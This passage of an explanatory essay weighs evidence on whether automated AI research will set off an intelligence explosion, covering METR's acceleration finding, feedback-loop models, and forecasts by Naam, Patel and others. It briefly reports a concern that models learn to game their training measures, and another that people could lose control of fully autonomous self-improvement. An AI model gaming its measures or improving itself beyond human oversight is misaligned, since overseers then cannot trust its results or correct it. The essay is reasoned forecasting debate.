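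Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his views and was surprised that so many others were surprised. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and it later reported about 1.7 in the card for a smaller model. He has a point, since 1.9 would not have surprised anyone who had read and believed those cards. But the cards were Anthropic's claims about itself, and in August the public and private versions of its risk report had differed on this number.

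Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, separated two conclusions that other people treated as one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that he had become much more confident that AI research would soon be fully automated, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He had become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

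He splits the feedback loop into three steps. In the first, better models supply more research labour, and he now thinks this step is much stronger than he used to think. In the second, more labour has to produce more research even though computing power hasn't sped up. Some economists thought scarce computing power would block this almost completely. A doubling driven by labour rules out that strong view, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always found more plausible. In the third, more research has to produce better models, and he learned only a little about this step.

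Davidson points out that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration still can't dismiss it. If labour didn't rise much, the same effort must be producing more progress than before, which strengthens the last step instead of the first. Anyone who accepts that progress got faster has to become more confident in one step or the other.

### What a doubling can and can't settle

METR measured an acceleration while people still run the research, which most people who expect a gradual takeoff predicted. Christiano expects AI to help a little, then a lot, with everyone able to watch. Yudkowsky's theory barely covers systems below his threshold, so it neither predicted the doubling nor ruled it out. If Christiano would have given the doubling a 70% chance and Yudkowsky 50%, which are plausible numbers that neither man has stated, it would favour Christiano by only 1.4 to 1. The doubling alone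 also doesn't show that *r* is above 1.

The assessment counts more clearly against people who expected very little to happen before full automation. In a joint essay a year earlier, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that partial automation would speed up research, but not dramatically. Anthropic's safety policy uses "dramatically accelerated" to mean precisely a doubling. Whether a doubling is dramatic is debatable, but the shared forecast looks too low.

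The next few readings of the same index would be more informative than this one. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI fully automates research, even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. A pace of 2 is therefore consistent with a weak loop. If the pace passed 3 and kept climbing while computing power grew as before, that would be very hard to explain without a strong loop. If the pace stays near 2 through 2027 while AI takes over a growing share of the research, something else is holding progress back, and computing power would be the first thing to suspect.

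Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. She doesn't present this as her forecast. But if progress by then is fast but short of superintelligence, the acceleration didn't compound as the calculation assumes. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR's reasons are among the material that Anthropic removed.

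None of this distinguishes Yudkowsky's view from Christiano's, since both expect the loop to be strong in the end. That takes evidence from outside the company. If Anthropic's models were improving eight times as fast as before while world output still grew at 3%, the world would look much more like the one Yudkowsky described. If discoveries, revenue and then growth picked up in step with the index, it would look like Christiano's. METR has started to look at discoveries. It lists an August 2026 note in which two of its researchers examine whether people are finding software flaws, theorems and algorithms faster than they used to.

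Comparing companies would test Hanson's side of the argument. The pooled figure of 1.4 is compatible with everyone speeding up together, and also with Anthropic moving at 2 times the old pace while its rivals lag. If the rivals are at 1.4, Anthropic would gain more than half a year on them every year, measured at the old pace, and a company two months ahead today would soon have a lead that Hanson thought no single project could get. Nobody can tell yet which is happening, because METR has published this kind of assessment for only one company.

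## Ramez Naam's case against an imminent intelligence explosion, and the replies

On 27 September 2026, Ramez Naam wrote on the economics blog Noahpinion that he saw no sign of AI progress accelerating. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Naam isn't usually pessimistic about technology. He foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did, and he expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. But he doesn't expect runaway improvement. He estimated that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself.

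### The steps of the argument

Naam accepts that AI already helps to build AI and is superhuman at some narrow tasks. He questions whether even fully automated research would set off an intelligence explosion, so evidence that AI is taking over research doesn't by itself refute him.

Naam starts from the gap between benchmarks and real research. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes this step as the claim that OpenAI's data show AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. OpenAI's later figures partly support this, since in October its agents finished only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. But that was double the share in March, so the data are better evidence of what AI can do now than of what it will be able to do in a year.

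Naam next argues that impressive gains in AI's abilities add less and less to the speed of research. Kwa estimates, for example, that eight times as much code made research at Anthropic only about 1.7 times as fast.

Progress also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so keeping the same pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. Naam suspects that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

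One reply is that AI can help pay for those resources. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips for building better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can produce self-sustaining acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. The acceleration would be slower than a purely software-driven one, because somebody has to build the chips, and it would look more like the takeoff Christiano expects.

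In a follow-up post, Naam argued that large swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. The estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers is a poor guide to progress if most of them would get in each other's way.

### Where a factor of 5 to 10 could come from

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the strength is three numbers multiplied together:

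- the returns to research effort, which is *r* from the earlier estimates
- how much research effort effectively grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds staff or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows unless someone does. Because the numbers are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the product by the same proportion.

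Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch AI index that Anthropic adapted for its own scores. They calculate that each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive to keep progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came out. At that rate, the feedback loop between AI ability and AI research is about 60% as strong as it would need to be.

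Naam's shortfall is three to six times as large as that, so people shouldn't quote it as the paper's result. To get a shortfall of 5 to 10 by changing only the 9%, you would have to assume each point makes research just 1.5–3% more productive. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing a weak loop, which would support a lower figure. The 9% could well be too high, since it rests on reports from engineers, and METR's 2025 trial showed how unreliable those can be, but cutting it to a third or a sixth is a large correction.

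The other inputs are no more certain. The paper cites two estimates of how quickly AI algorithms improve overall, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. On the model's logarithmic scale, the second is about 1.8 times as fast as the first, which is proportionally a larger gap than the one between 9% and 15%. The investment firm Paradigm built a web game, *RSI Simulator*, on this kind of model, and in it Robinson (2026) also warns players that the results depend heavily on the parameters.

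A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. At 60% of the required strength, each unit of progress from extra staff and chips leads to another 0.6 units, which lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units including the first. The table applies this sum to Naam's range. The sum is a simplification because it keeps the loop's strength constant and ignores the growth of training runs.

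| | Gain in research productivity per point | Strength compared with what is needed | Long-run pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, shortfall of 10 | 1.5% | 10% | 1.1 times |
| Naam, shortfall of 5 | 3% | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 9% | 60% | 2.5 times |
| Self-sustaining | 15% | 100% | Keeps rising |

### What the doubling at Anthropic does to the argument

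METR's finding contradicts the claim that there were no signs of acceleration. Naam couldn't have seen METR's best evidence, the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. But Anthropic reported a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 around the time his essay came out, and METR found a milder acceleration, by a factor of 1.4, when it pooled every developer. Naam is still right that nobody has seen *runaway* acceleration, since one doubling in a year may or may not be followed by more.

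The finding is less direct evidence about the strength of the loop. If the loop were as weak as Naam thinks, AI should make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run. METR's estimates imply that AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. If that speedup lasts for years, the shortfall must be much smaller than 5.

The speedup may not last. If AI doubled every researcher's output this year and then got no better at helping, progress would double at once, then drift back towards the old rate as ideas got harder to find. In the first year, this would look the same as a strong feedback loop. Some of the help also came from models that improved because companies trained them with more computing power, not because AI was improving itself.

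Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for a burst to end, which they call a "growth spurt". If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, it can reduce the total computing power needed by at most half. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

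Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith summarises, find that AI progress has sped up, but they still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. They find that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no strong diminishing returns. That finding would answer Naam directly if outsiders could see the redacted evidence. Naam compares the task lengths in *AI 2027* with companies' internal measurements. This comparison supports his point about benchmarks and real work, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster.

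On balance, METR's finding refutes Naam's claim about visible acceleration, at least for Anthropic, and makes his factor of 5 to 10 look too high. It doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote before METR's assessment came out, concluded that the loop couldn't yet sustain itself, but they said the gain per point had been rising and might soon be large enough.

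### What Naam says he could have missed

Naam says he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. He also says a breakthrough could change the outlook, and he wants better data.

Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish much the same figures that Chan and colleagues asked for. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research. That gap is important because this computing power roughly indicates the size of the automated workforce.

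Outsiders could use those figures to recalculate the loop's strength every few months. If each point on the index added more than 15% to research productivity, and the threshold hadn't moved, Naam's main argument would have failed. The evidence would support him if the gain stayed at a few per cent while AI took over more of the work.

### Why Patel expects AI research to go the way of mathematics

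Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, changed his mind in the other direction. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expects the progress that follows to produce superintelligence by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower bar than AI far beyond them.

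Besides METR's report, Patel cites OpenAI's spending on its own tools. The heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This shows how much the researchers value the tools, but it measures an input to research rather than its output.

Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 it won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. He thinks AI improves this fast in any field where people can check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, and that AI research is one of those fields.

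Toby Ord objects that AI has learned to prove things without showing much sign that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more than a hundred proofs. AI companies mostly want a recipe for training a better model and don't much mind whether anyone knows why it works, so an AI that tirelessly tried combinations of existing ideas would be extremely useful to them.

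Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper. Many researchers had already worked with attention, its central mechanism. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. He may be right, but the right combination is easier to pick out in hindsight. An AI searching in 2015 would have had many other combinations to test, and each test takes computing power. The biggest weakness in the analogy is that checking a formal proof takes much less.

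Smith also quotes Patel's point that today's AIs already work about ten times as fast as people and don't need to stop. An AI that runs day and night at that speed does about 42 times as much in a week as someone who works 40 hours. But working faster doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run.

### Objections that Patel accepts and rejects

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied to readers, including one who uses AI at work every day and said he saw no sign of such improvement. Patel largely agreed. He said that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that he had spent a year and a half arguing that they are less productive because they can't learn on the job. He said GPT-6 can't edit his videos, even though it can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

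He denies that this rules out rapid general progress. He says GPT-6 is also narrow, yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made between those two models.

GPT-3 came out in 2020, so Patel is predicting about six years of progress in one. That is within the range Davidson and Houlden take seriously, but it would be hard to achieve with full training runs. At recent rates, six years of progress is a millionfold gain in effective compute. If each round of improvement took three months, each of the year's four rounds would have to multiply effective compute by about 32.

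Cindy Wu argued that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and in collecting the data to support them. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many unsolved math problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

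He also argued that advances on narrow tasks spread to other tasks because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other things.

This is a good answer about methods, but having measures doesn't guarantee quick improvement on them. Text prediction is easy to score, but you can't reliably tell from a better score which useful abilities a model will gain. The relativity test is much closer to what people care about, but each attempt requires training a new model. Cunningham and colleagues also show how progress could stay narrow, with AI becoming superb at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data holds back its ability to do other jobs.

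To answer the point about data, Patel paid for a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which Patel says used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing. Han compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text, and Patel argues that an AI researcher could do this work without being an expert in anything else.

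The study weakens the data objection for pretraining. It used publicly released datasets, and it provides little evidence about the later stages of training, where models practise specific kinds of work and where Wu worries most about gaming. It also fits poorly with Patel's transformer example, because it suggests that new architectures accounted for the smaller part of recent progress.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

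### If AI could do every research task

Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, disputes a step Patel's argument depends on. He thinks AI could do 100% of the tasks in most intellectual jobs without causing any abrupt change. People can hand work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it. They are left with the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but still essential.

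Narayanan uses programming as his precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, and they ship software moderately faster, but they still need engineers and it's unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same pattern as the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, 26% in August, rises towards 100%. This prediction could be tested soon, and he will have been wrong about a case he chose himself if the share approaches 100% and progress becomes several times faster.

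Narayanan treats fully autonomous self-improvement, with no people involved between tasks, as a separate matter. He thinks people could lose control at that point, and that this kind of self-improvement is a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

Patel's forecast is also easy to check because it has dates. If AI still can't match the best human researchers at the end of 2028, the first half of it will have failed. But the most informative evidence would come after AI does match them. Patel expects about six years' worth of progress in the year after that, while Naam doubts that even full automation would set off an explosion. If progress in that year were only two or three times as fast as before, Naam's account of the loop would look much better than Patel's.

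Two other forecasters gave probabilities for a similar event in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil of Mechanize gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given the outcome at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam by 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

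### Smith's doubt that the answer matters

Noah Smith, who runs Noahpinion, has no firm view on who is right. In his preface to Naam's essay, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He thinks it will look godlike by 2040 whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. In November he added that discussions of AI safety focus too much on whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

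Smith is right that "no explosion" is a poor reason to relax. Naam himself forecasts incredibly rapid progress, and AI could become dangerous on that path too. But the thirteen years between 2027 and 2040 would give governments time to pass laws, researchers time to test safety methods on weaker systems, and people time to notice what was going wrong. The dispute between Naam and Patel therefore mostly affects how soon regulation has to work, not whether AI needs it.
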